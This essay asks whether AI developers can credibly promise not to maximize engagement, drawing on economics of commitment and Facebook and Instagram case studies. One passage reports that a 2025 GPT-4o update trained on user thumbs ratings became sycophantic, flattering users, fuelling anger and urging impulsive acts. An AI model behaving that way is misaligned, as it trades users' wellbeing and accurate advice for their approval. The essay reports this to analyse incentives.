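# Can AI developers credibly commit to not maximizing engagement?

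## What engagement is and what makes a promise to limit it believable

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Companies measure it by time spent, messages sent, return visits or active users (the number of different people who use the product in a day or a week). They also track retention, the share of users still using the product after a given period. At many consumer technology companies, these are the core metrics, the few numbers managers use to judge a product and its team.

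Maximizing engagement means choosing designs, or training a model, to raise use, whether or not users are better off. Thousands of lawsuits accuse social media companies of doing this. AI assistants have now reached a similar scale. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly active users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Some developers say they do not try to hold people's attention, but a growing part of their revenue depends on use. Whether anyone should believe them depends on both their sincerity and what they would gain and lose by breaking the promise, though outsiders can estimate only the gains and losses.

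### How a company can raise use of a chatbot

The simplest methods of increasing engagement come from older apps. A notification brings back a user who has closed the app. A follow-up question at the end of an answer, such as an offer to turn the advice into a weekly plan, encourages the user to send another message. Memory, which stores facts about a user between conversations, makes the assistant more useful on each return and makes leaving harder, because a rival's assistant would start without those facts. Any of these can be good for the user, but a follow-up question written to help may be worded exactly like one written to prolong the chat.

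Companies often settle such choices with A/B tests, in which they give randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compare what the groups do. If a company keeps whichever version brings more visits, its product will drift towards higher engagement over many tests, even if no designer set out to make it hard to stop using.

Training can bring the same pressure into the wording of a chatbot's answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model on example answers. It then has the model write responses to prompts, scores each response with several reward signals (correctness, safety, whether users like it) and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI then gives a candidate model to a small group of users in an A/B test and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences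 and "usage patterns".

In April 2025 this procedure went wrong. An update to the model GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings, among other changes, and made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users instead of telling them what was accurate or useful. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched the update because the A/B test looked good. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI judged that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

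This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI trying to increase the time users spent. Training used users' immediate approval as a proxy for their benefit, so it favored responses that users liked even when those responses didn't benefit them. If a developer rewarded return visits instead, the model could drift in the same way towards whatever makes people come back. OpenAI does not name return visits among its reward signals, though its list is open-ended.

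### Four promises that sound alike

Developers' statements on this subject tend to run together four promises that bind a company in very different ways.

A company can keep a promise not to target time spent while working hard to raise the number of messages or daily users. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), for instance, rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success but says the company watches whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. A promise not to target any measure of use would close that gap, but it would be a strange promise for a business to make, since use is also the easiest sign to observe that a product works at all.

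A promise to carry no advertising, like the one in Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* about its assistant Claude, concerns where the company's money comes from. It removes one reason to pursue engagement but does not change the company's targets. The promise to accept lower use when that is better for users is the only one of the four that necessarily requires the company to give something up. The natural way to test it is with a welfare feature, meaning a product change presented as good for users that could be expected to reduce use, such as a break reminder or a time limit. A company might set no engagement target and still cancel a break reminder on learning that it cut daily visits by 3%.

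### Why more use can leave people worse off

One objection is that no such promise is needed, because people choose how to spend their time and presumably value a product more if they spend more time with it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tests that assumption with smartphones.

Their experiment ran from March to July 2020. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the subject, and analysed data from the 1,933 who stayed to the end. Each participant installed an Android app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these six.

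The researchers then assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other. A quarter of participants learned that they would receive a bonus of about $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use during one three-week period. Sixty percent got a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app, but were not paid to use it. When they reached a limit, the app closed, and most could not immediately override the limit.

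The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it lasted. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the same people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. That persistence is characteristic of habit, in which using the apps today increases the desire to use them tomorrow. The limit tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Of those who had it, 89% set a limit low enough to restrict their use at some point, and 78% still had one at the end. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they already used the apps exactly as much as they intended.

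Allcott and colleagues used these results to fit a model that estimates the share of total use caused by self-control problems. The model includes habit and temptation. Habit is a stock of past use that carries over from each period to the next and makes further use more attractive. Temptation makes the apps more appealing at the moment of use, but not when people plan ahead. Removing temptation reduces use directly, by an amount they took to be the 22 minutes that the limits saved. Habit then enlarges the reduction, because people who use the apps less now want to use them less later. They estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

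Participants vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, reports that the figure is under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. It estimates the loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across 254 million American social media users. It also gives estimates of the total value people get from a single social media platform, which range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. So people can overuse a product and still be much better off with it than without it. The measured gains in well-being from cutting down were also modest. The bonus group improved by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly from better concentration, and the limit group had no statistically clear gain.

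These numbers come from volunteers at the start of a pandemic who were guided through setting limits as part of the surveys, and the 31% depends on the model's assumptions. The figure shouldn't be applied to chatbots, which people use for tax questions and computer code as well as for company. The brief's distinction between addictive and merely engaging features does apply to them. A feature is addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if they are glad of the extra time. Both kinds raise minutes of use, so both will pass an A/B test that counts minutes. To find out which kind it has built, a company needs to measure something else, such as whether people would pay to have the feature switched off.

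About 12 of the 22 minutes that the limits saved went to other apps on the same phone, where people were less likely to have set limits. If only one company limits engagement, it can therefore expect part of the use it loses to go to other apps.

### What an extra hour of use is worth

How much a company gives up by limiting engagement depends on how its users pay. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra hour of chatting costs a developer 5 cents in computing.

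| How the user pays | Extra revenue from the hour | Computing cost | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 15 cents | 5 cents | 10 cents |
| Flat subscription, $20 a month | nothing | 5 cents | minus 5 cents |
| Price per use | 10 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |

A developer funded by advertising earns more when people spend more time on its product, and users have no financial reason to stop because the extra time is free. Under per-use pricing, the developer also earns more from heavier use, but customers pay for that use and so have a reason to limit it. By this reasoning, a flat subscription seems to fit best with a promise to limit engagement, since the developer collects the same fee regardless of use and would prefer that subscribers use the product less.

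That holds only until the renewal date. If the extra hour makes the user one percentage point more likely to renew, it adds 20 cents to next month's expected revenue, and the loss of 5 cents becomes a gain of 15. A company selling subscriptions can therefore profit from making use habitual, even when each extra hour loses money in the current month. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that as the systems move "from novelty to habit", use becomes deeper and more persistent, and that this predictability strengthens the platform's economics.

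Real companies mix these three sources of revenue. OpenAI sells subscriptions, charges developers by use and carries advertising. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which also contains its promise not to optimize for time spent, OpenAI planned to show ads to free users and subscribers to its $8-a-month Go plan, but not to those on more expensive plans. The ads would appear below answers when a product was relevant. Revenue from these ads depends more on the number of such answers than on time spent, so the promise affects the advertising business only indirectly.

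### Why a sincere promise can fail

A company can make a promise sincerely and still have good reason to break it later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why, using governments as the example. Suppose the best outcome is that nobody builds houses on a flood plain, so the government announces that it will build no dams there. People expect that once houses are standing, the government will find it best to protect them. They build, and the government then builds the dams. The same problem arises with patents, because once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone copy it, and inventors who expect that will not bother to invent.

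In each case, people act now on the policy they expect later. By the time the government sets that policy, those actions are in the past, so a government that picks the best policy from then on ignores how expecting that policy affected them. Kydland and Prescott show that choosing afresh each time gives the best overall result only if expectations of later policy do not affect earlier choices, or if those choices do not affect the outcome. The problem arises even when the government looks arbitrarily far ahead and wants only what its citizens want.

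An AI developer is in a similar position, but also has a profit motive. While it is winning users, a promise of restraint is valuable to it, because people who believe the promise will confide in the assistant, let it store memories about them and build their work around it. Once they have done so, the developer's best course may be to earn more from each of them. But users can leave more easily than a house can be moved, and the easier leaving is, the less the company gains by breaking its promise. Memory and habit make leaving harder, so they increase the profit from a broken promise as well as increasing use.

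A company's promise is more believable if the company can be sued for breaking it. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of corporations, and Thomas Schelling (1956) writes in *An Essay on Bargaining* that this right "is the power to accept a commitment." Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract, because nobody could rely on its word.

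Reputation may lead people to keep promises that no court will enforce. Schelling thinks many agreements hold only because the future dealings that trust makes possible are worth more than the gain from cheating once. But reputation can have this effect only if others can see both what was promised and what was done. His examples of promises that fail this test include an employee's promise not to steal from stock and a country's agreement to stimulate exports "as much as possible". The visible results have many causes, so they prove little about whether anyone kept the promise. Schelling suggests restating the agreement in terms of something observable, even if it is not what the parties care about.

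Outsiders cannot verify the promise "We do not optimize for time spent." Use may rise because the model got better or because the company tried to increase it, and only people inside the company can tell which. Users can easily check whether an assistant shows advertisements or has notifications off by default. These features are only indirectly related to whether the product serves its users, which is what outsiders care about, but a developer that wants to be believed may have to make promises about them.

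Vague terms also make a commitment easier to abandon. Schelling observes that someone who backs down from a commitment needs an "excuse", preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment. A company that had promised not to maximize "engagement" could later claim that it had meant only the number of minutes people spend using its product.

### When breaking the promise pays

All of this fits into one inequality. Let *g* be what a company would gain in a year by breaking its promise, *q* the chance in that year that someone catches it, and *C* the total cost to the company if caught, including fines, damages, departing customers and staff who resign. The promise holds, as far as money goes, while

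*g* < *q* × *C*.

A company's promise is a credible commitment if the company would lose more than it gained by breaking it, because others then have reason to believe the promise.

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year from advertising, and breaking its promise to limit engagement would raise both use and revenue by 5%. The yearly gain from breaking the promise, *g*, is then $50 million. If getting caught would cost $500 million, the developer has a financial reason to keep its promise only if the yearly chance of getting caught is above 10%. At exactly 10%, it would take ten years on average to get caught, and the $500 million gained by then would equal the cost.

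Now let the business grow while the cost of getting caught stays put.

| Yearly advertising revenue | Gain from a breach (*g*) | Chance of being caught that *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | 10% |
| $3 billion | $150 million | 30% |
| $10 billion | $500 million | 100% |

At $10 billion, a company certain to be caught would still break even. The upper rows are plausible. OpenAI announced on August 31, 2026 that ChatGPT's advertising had reached an annualized rate of $1 billion, less than 200 days after launch. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that by early December Friar put the rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the Cyber Monday sales. An annualized rate scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year, and a holiday peak may not last. Still, a penalty that would have deterred a breach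 in August could be too small by Christmas. Penalties that grow with the company avoid this problem. If *C* were always half of yearly advertising revenue, the threshold would stay at 10%.

The first social media addiction case to reach trial gives a real example of *C*. Allcott and colleagues report that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and set damages at $6 million. Even if damages of that size were certain, they would not deter a company that stood to gain $50 million a year. It would take 84 such verdicts to exceed $500 million, which is conceivable given that thousands of suits are still pending.

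The inequality is rough because it treats a company as a single calculating decision-maker. Some managers would keep a promise at a loss, and others might break it without noticing, through a long run of A/B tests that each looked harmless. The inequality also assumes that revenue rises in proportion to use, which is generous because advertisers' budgets may not grow enough to fill the extra ad space. Finally, *q* is close to zero for any promise worded so loosely that no particular act would count as breaking it, however large the stated penalty.

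### What to ask of each case

Technology, gambling and games companies have been making such promises, by choice or because they were forced to, for much longer than AI developers have. We can compare their record with AI developers' promises by asking four questions.

1. What did the measure cost in use? This is the nearest available stand-in for *g*, since the use a company gives up is roughly what it would regain by backing out. A measure that cost nothing is weak evidence that a company will keep one that hurts.
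2. Who could see whether the company complied? The answer may be any user, a regulator with access to internal data, or nobody outside the building. It sets the ceiling on *q*.
3. Who could punish a breach, and how heavily? A court, a regulator, an owner or departing customers may each supply part of *C*.
4. How long did the measure last, and what ended it? Some measures end in an open rollback, with an announcement. Others stay in place by name while a change of default or of scope empties them, and those endings are easier to miss.

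## Facebook's 2018 News Feed change and its experiment with fewer notifications

In January 2018 Facebook, the company now called Meta, told users that it expected them to spend less time on its social network and that this would be good for them. It was changing the News Feed, the personalized scroll of posts where people spent most of their time on Facebook. The company already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that Facebook would also predict which posts would start conversations and show those higher up. Posts from friends and family would move up, and articles and videos from publishers would move down.

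Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that he expected the News Feed change to reduce time spent and some measures of engagement. He also expected it to help the business in the long run, so he was not offering to lose money on it.

### What the 50 million hours were worth

Later that month, Facebook (2018) reported in its results for 2017 that it had cut time spent on the platform by roughly 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, attributed the drop to the new ranking. But Zuckerberg said in Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call* that it came from changes to video recommendations and other quality changes made in the last quarter of 2017, before he announced the new ranking.

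He put the drop at about 5% of time spent, which SiliconANGLE (2018) calculated as a little over two minutes a day for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users. These figures imply that the average daily user went from about 43 minutes a day to 41.

Facebook's shares briefly fell more than 4% in after-hours trading, then recovered to trade 1.4% higher, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*. Revenue for the quarter had grown 47% from a year earlier, and the average price of an ad had risen 43%.

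David Wehner, the chief financial officer, also explained on the call that the lost time mattered so little because passive video earned Facebook less per minute than other uses of the app. People scrolling through friends' posts see more ads than people watching one long clip. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said the effect of the new ranking on ad revenue was "certainly not clearly negative". If the lost hours had earned the average rate, they would have cost Facebook about $670 million that quarter. That estimate is too high because these were the least profitable hours and the company's advertising revenue includes Instagram's.

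Daily active users in the United States and Canada also fell by 700,000 from the previous quarter, and Wehner said the quality changes had contributed. The drop was less than 0.4% of the region's daily users, and he did not expect it to continue. Still, for a company that sells advertising, losing a daily user is worse than losing two minutes from a user who stays, because the company loses all of that person's time.

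### A new measure in place of time

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a large collection of internal documents to American regulators and Congress, and newspapers began publishing their contents. The documents describe a motive that Zuckerberg had left out of his announcement. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. People had been writing fewer original posts for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline. Staff feared that users might eventually leave.

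The two motives are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. If that is right, the same change would serve both users and the business, so nobody can tell from the change alone which motive led to it.

Facebook built its new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in little over a month. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, then used the answers and its own experiments to decide how many points each type of interaction would get.

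| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

It then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The multipliers reflected what the survey respondents had said, that who they interacted with mattered more to them than the type of interaction. A comment could count as significant if it had at least about five different words. The scale took no account of what people wrote, so an insult of that length between strangers could score 9 points, while a like between them scored 0.3.

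So Facebook gave up some time spent and pursued interactions instead. The day after the announcement, Axios (2018) reported that the company would measure success by engagement with content, such as comments, rather than by time spent. The new measure also served the older goal of getting more people to use Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, MSI reduced time on the platform, slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Metz quotes an internal note from November 2019 that lists daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed among the things that rose during 2018. The two accounts conflict on time unless people spent longer reading their feeds but watched less video elsewhere on Facebook, which is possible. Both report gains in daily users, the measure Facebook most needed to keep from falling.

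### Angrier posts, and the fixes that leaders declined

Publishers and political parties soon learned that the new ranking rewarded divisive and negative posts. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his most divisive material was spreading best. One list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. That November, a Facebook researcher found that links with more negative comments got more clicks, at BuzzFeed and at 13 other popular publishers and sites. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook that the change had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative.

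Peretti and the parties had their own reasons to blame Facebook, and the Polish figure is the party's own estimate. Their complaints are more persuasive because Facebook's data scientists, who had no such reasons, came to similar conclusions. The data scientists also found that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and that users found them more meaningful, but in their surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

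Staff proposed several fixes, including weakening a part of the formula that promoted a post if the algorithm predicted that people would comment on it or share it further down a long chain of reshares. Early tests showed that doing this for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. By her account of the meeting, he was willing to test the extension, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

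This is much better evidence about Facebook's willingness to lose use than the 50 million hours. Facebook's leader was considering a specific proposal with a known benefit to users and a possible drop in a core metric, and he made it a condition that the metric not drop. The evidence comes from one manager's notes, and Facebook's leader did leave the narrower fix in place. Facebook went further on politics in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024).

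Facebook had an easier time reducing the weight it gave the angry-face emoji when ranking posts. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing a Washington Post report, writes that Facebook had weighted the emoji at five times a like, and that its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook first cut the weight to 1.5 and in 2020 planned to cut it to zero. Staff had considered 0.5, and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public. When the weight reached zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity did not change, so Facebook could have made the change years earlier without reducing use.

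Facebook disputed this overall account. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, which he said research showed had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization system and that the company had a team to limit this. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", since Facebook had already counted likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests before the launch. Fortune (2021) quotes Facebook's broader objection that nobody can fairly judge it from "a curated selection out of millions of documents". The objection is reasonable, but only Facebook can provide the remaining documents.

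### How long the restraint lasted

Nobody outside the company could have checked any of this in 2018. Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook does not normally share figures for time spent, and the figure of 50 million hours was the company's own estimate. No contract, court order or regulator required Facebook to keep time spent down. Securities law punishes companies for giving investors false figures, but it would not have stopped Facebook from changing its mind the next quarter.

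Facebook partly reversed the change in some countries within months. In April 2018, according to the note that Metz quotes, the company found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. Its staff concluded that they could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video, which Zuckerberg had promised to show less of. By the end of September, Facebook was combining the two approaches in 11 countries. Early in 2019, its ranking team decided that MSI no longer helped increase visits and that ranking public content was the better strategy. Facebook kept the name MSI and revised the weights, but it had given up the emphasis on friends over video wherever that emphasis reduced the number of daily users.

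Meta's managers also continued to track time spent. At the 2026 trial in Los Angeles that ended in a $6 million verdict, the plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg had aimed for double-digit increases in time spent. According to the Island Times, Zuckerberg replied that the company had once had such goals but had since changed its approach. The lawyer also produced later "milestones" for Instagram, which Meta owns. The Daily Journal reports that these projected a rise in daily use from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the app valuable. A milestone may be a forecast or a target, depending on what happens to a team that misses it, and outsiders seldom learn that.

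### Fewer notifications, and a year's wait

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment that Facebook later published as "Notifications: why less is more". Facebook sent one group of users only relevant notifications and compared them with a control group for more than a year. The users with filtered notifications spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more time on it than the control group.

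A likely explanation is that people who receive many trivial notifications learn to ignore them all, and need months to learn that the remaining ones are worth opening. Microsoft saw the opposite when it deliberately worsened results on its search engine, Bing. Users at first worked harder to refine their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Which of these effects a company sees depends on how long it runs the test. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. Suppose, for illustration, that filtering notifications lowers use by 2% for six months and raises it by 1% from then on. A two-week test would show only a loss. After six months the company would have lost the equivalent of 12% of one month's use, and it would need another twelve months to make that up. A manager with a half-yearly target would therefore cancel the filter, although a patient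 company would keep it even if it cared only about use.

Early effects on engagement also reversed in other cases. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook switched off some of its penalties for low-quality posts, including clickbait, for a group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks but had more than recovered after three months.

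These reversals seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues gathered 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, and most of them thought that short-run and long-run effects usually point in the same direction. They suspected that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they are more interesting to read about. Netflix found that in 95% of 200 tests, the results at two weeks and at two months would have led to the same decision, though that comparison would miss any effect that took a year to appear. Microsoft also could not find a single experiment in which a clear effect had later become a clear effect in the opposite direction.

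Some kinds of restraint therefore reduce use for as long as they last. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds arranged mostly by date instead of by predicted engagement, and over three months time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter had kept a group of users on such a feed since 2016, and years later they were still seeing about 38% fewer posts a day. Sending fewer prompts can also reduce use in the long run. For more than a year, Pinterest tested badges, the marks on an app's icon that show something new is waiting. The badges raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run, so removing them would have caused a lasting loss of daily users.

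Companies can also cut notifications without losing engagement, even at first. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram's engineers used a model to estimate which notifications would most change what a user did, and sent mainly those. They sent far fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. Users could notice that they were getting fewer notifications, but they could not tell whether Instagram had cut the ones that tempted them or only the ones that had little effect on them.

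A company that keeps such a measure for years has shown that it can wait out a temporary loss, which matters somewhat at a firm that judges most changes within two weeks. But this doesn't show that it would accept a permanent loss. Instagram's break reminder is a closer test of that, because it is meant to make people close the app.

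## Instagram's break reminder, from optional tool to court settlement

Instagram launched the reminder, called Take a Break, in December 2021. Users who switched it on chose how long a session could run before the app suggested a pause. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who had earlier announced Facebook's News Feed change, presented the feature in a blog post the day before he testified to Congress about social media's effects on young people. According to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, he wrote that in early tests more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on.

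Mosseri did not mention how few teenagers set break reminders. According to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026), lawyers for several states produced an internal document at an August 2026 trial in Oakland, California, that put adoption at 1.8% of teenagers. At that rate, 18 of every 1,000 teenagers would have turned the reminder on, and about 17 would have kept it on.

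George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, testified that his team found fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had switched the tool on and then taken the break, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. This is even lower than the adoption figure, but it is also a stricter measure. The two figures may come from different dates, but if they describe the same months, about one in eleven of the teenagers who adopted the tool took a break.

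So few teenagers took the breaks that even if each of them had cut their time on Instagram by a fifth, the total time teenagers spent there would have fallen by only about 0.03%. The launch is therefore little evidence of whether Instagram would accept lower use. Its leaders had to decide that when staff proposed turning the reminder on for people who had not asked for it.

### Why Instagram left the reminder off

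Volichenko's team argued that the reminder should be on by default for younger teenagers, because people are far more likely to use a feature they have to turn off than one they have to turn on. Leadership refused. Volichenko testified that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had similarly declined to launch a ranking fix if it would materially reduce MSI.

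Volichenko also said that if a default setting caused a large decline in these metrics, managers at each level would have to justify the drop to their own superiors. When he raised the reminder's low adoption, he said, his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect the company against coming lawsuits, and asked him to announce the findings as improvements to the tool. A manager at Instagram could get into trouble for reducing use, but apparently not for running a safety feature that hardly anyone used.

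The same thing happened with Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. Adoption among teenagers was 8.7%, and leaders declined to turn the feature on by default for younger teenagers. Volichenko said that making the safety features default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. His evidence shows that managers expected to lose engagement and would not accept the loss, but not whether teenagers would have spent 1% less time on Instagram or 10% less.

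Documents from 2023 support his account. MLex (2026) quotes one in which staff wrote that Instagram relied mainly on opt-in tools "to minimize harm to the ecosystem" and that this had been ineffective at reducing problematic use. Instagram also set strict rules on whom to notify about the tools and left long gaps between notices. Only 33% of teenagers knew that Take a Break existed.

Better publicity alone would probably not have been enough. If the 33% awareness and 1.8% adoption figures are from the same period, only about one in eighteen of the teenagers who knew about the reminder had adopted it. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director and the states' first witness, compared the design to an airbag that drivers must switch on for every trip. He called the feature "designed to fail", partly because users could snooze the reminder. The documents support a narrower charge, that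 Instagram's staff knew the opt-in design was failing and its leaders kept it because the alternative would have reduced use.

### Hidden likes and a longer minimum limit

Instagram had also made an earlier welfare feature optional, though for different reasons. In 2019 it began testing Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on other people's posts to relieve the pressure people felt to compete for likes. The test began in Canada and then expanded to several other countries. In May 2021 Instagram ended the trial and made hiding the counts an option, leaving them visible by default.

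Mosseri said at the time that hiding likes had affected people's feelings and their use of the app less than the company expected. He also said it had divided users, some of whom relied on the counts to see what was popular. That September, The Wall Street Journal reported, from the documents Haugen had collected, that staff had told Zuckerberg the test did not improve overall measures of well-being. Executives still argued for a launch because the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared about its users. If the test results were right, users lost little when Instagram made Daisy optional. But as the executives' argument shows, a company can gain credit for launching a welfare feature that it believes does not work.

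The other change weakened an existing tool. For some years, Instagram had let people set a daily time limit, after which the app showed a reminder. In February 2022, TechCrunch reported that the shortest limit was now 30 minutes, whereas users could previously choose 10 or 15. A 30-minute limit doesn't help someone who spends 25 minutes a day on Instagram and wants to spend less.

The report came in the same month that Meta announced the first worldwide quarterly fall in Facebook's daily users, which made it easy to suspect a commercial motive. But Instagram may simply have thought very short daily limits were redundant, because it had just launched Take a Break, which could prompt people during shorter sessions. The daily limit stayed in the settings under the same name, but it became less useful to people who wanted the strictest version.

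### Teen accounts and Meta's defense

In late 2024 Meta introduced teen accounts for users under 18, which turn on Take a Break by default. Users under 16 need a parent's consent to turn it off. In court, Mosseri called the original adoption rate disappointing but said it had "significantly improved" since, and that the new default made the early figures "entirely moot". Meta said in 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions on.

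The rise from 1.8% to 97% mostly shows the effect of defaults and is little evidence that teenagers take more breaks. The 97% covers a set of restrictions, and a 14-year-old who wants to remove them has to ask a parent first. A teenager can also leave the reminder on and dismiss it every time. The figure to compare with Volichenko's 0.165% is the share of teenagers who now stop scrolling when the reminder appears.

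Cross-examining Volichenko, Meta's lawyer Brian Stekloff also pointed out that even the low percentage amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed. Stekloff established that a reminder tied to session length would never reach someone who opens the app many times a day for a few minutes at a time, so low use of this one tool did not mean that Instagram was doing nothing for other teenagers. He asked whether the communication about the tool had been a sham. "No, it was accurate," Volichenko replied. He said the team had reached its goal, but he had not thought the goal ambitious enough.

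Mosseri objected that the states were focusing on one feature among many, and said that such problems have no "silver bullets". Paul Schmidt, who gave Meta's opening statement, accepted that some users struggle but argued that research shows no clear link between teenagers' use of social media and worse well-being. The Next Web's *The young ones are the best ones* reports that both sides cited the same internal survey. The states pointed to the one in five teenagers who felt worse after using the apps, and Meta to the 41% who felt positively.

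It is harder to say why Meta accepted a default in 2024 that it had refused a year or two before. Jason Slothouber, of the Colorado Attorney General's office, noted that the states had already sued by then. Meta's witnesses credited the wellbeing team. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that a 2023 meeting with Mosseri had allowed the team to push teen accounts through. Meta's lawyers also produced a 2023 email in which the team proposed to look beyond "near-term regulatory requirements".

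Both accounts may be true, but the dates fit the states' account better. Their investigation was well advanced by the 2023 meeting, and they filed suit that October. According to the joint motion to settle, as described in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), the negotiations lasted more than two years, so Meta was already bargaining with the states when it launched teen accounts. A team that had failed to win approval on the merits had a much stronger argument once the alternative was a trial.

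### Why the trial turned on what Meta said

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey brought the Oakland case to trial on August 18, 2026, ahead of 25 other states that had joined the same lawsuit. Eight jurors heard the evidence, but their verdict would have been advisory. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was to decide both liability and penalties.

She told the court that the case was not about the content on Meta's platforms. Section 230, a federal law, largely shields companies from lawsuits over such content. "The point of this trial is that Meta allegedly lied," she said, by misrepresenting whether its features were addictive. By that reasoning, there would have been no case if Meta had said nothing. This fits the states' deception claims better than their other claim, that Meta collected data from children under 13 without the parental consent required by the Children's Online Privacy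 Protection Act, because a company can break that law without saying anything false.

Under this theory, Instagram could lawfully have offered a break reminder that nobody used. It took a legal risk by telling parents that the reminder was promising without disclosing the adoption rate. Questioned by Slothouber, Mosseri confirmed that parents had no way of knowing at the time that only 1% or 2% of teenagers would use the feature, and that Meta had never disclosed the figure.

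Volichenko's answer that the communication was accurate helped Meta but did not defeat the states' claim. The states argued that Meta had withheld information that would have changed how parents understood its statements, and a true percentage can mislead when such information is left out. The parties settled before the judge ruled, so no court has decided whether the 90% figure was deceptive.

This kind of liability gives a company's public statements some force, because a state can sue over them. But it also makes saying nothing safer for the company than making a specific claim. A company worried about lawsuits could publish the adoption rate next to the flattering number, or it could publish neither.

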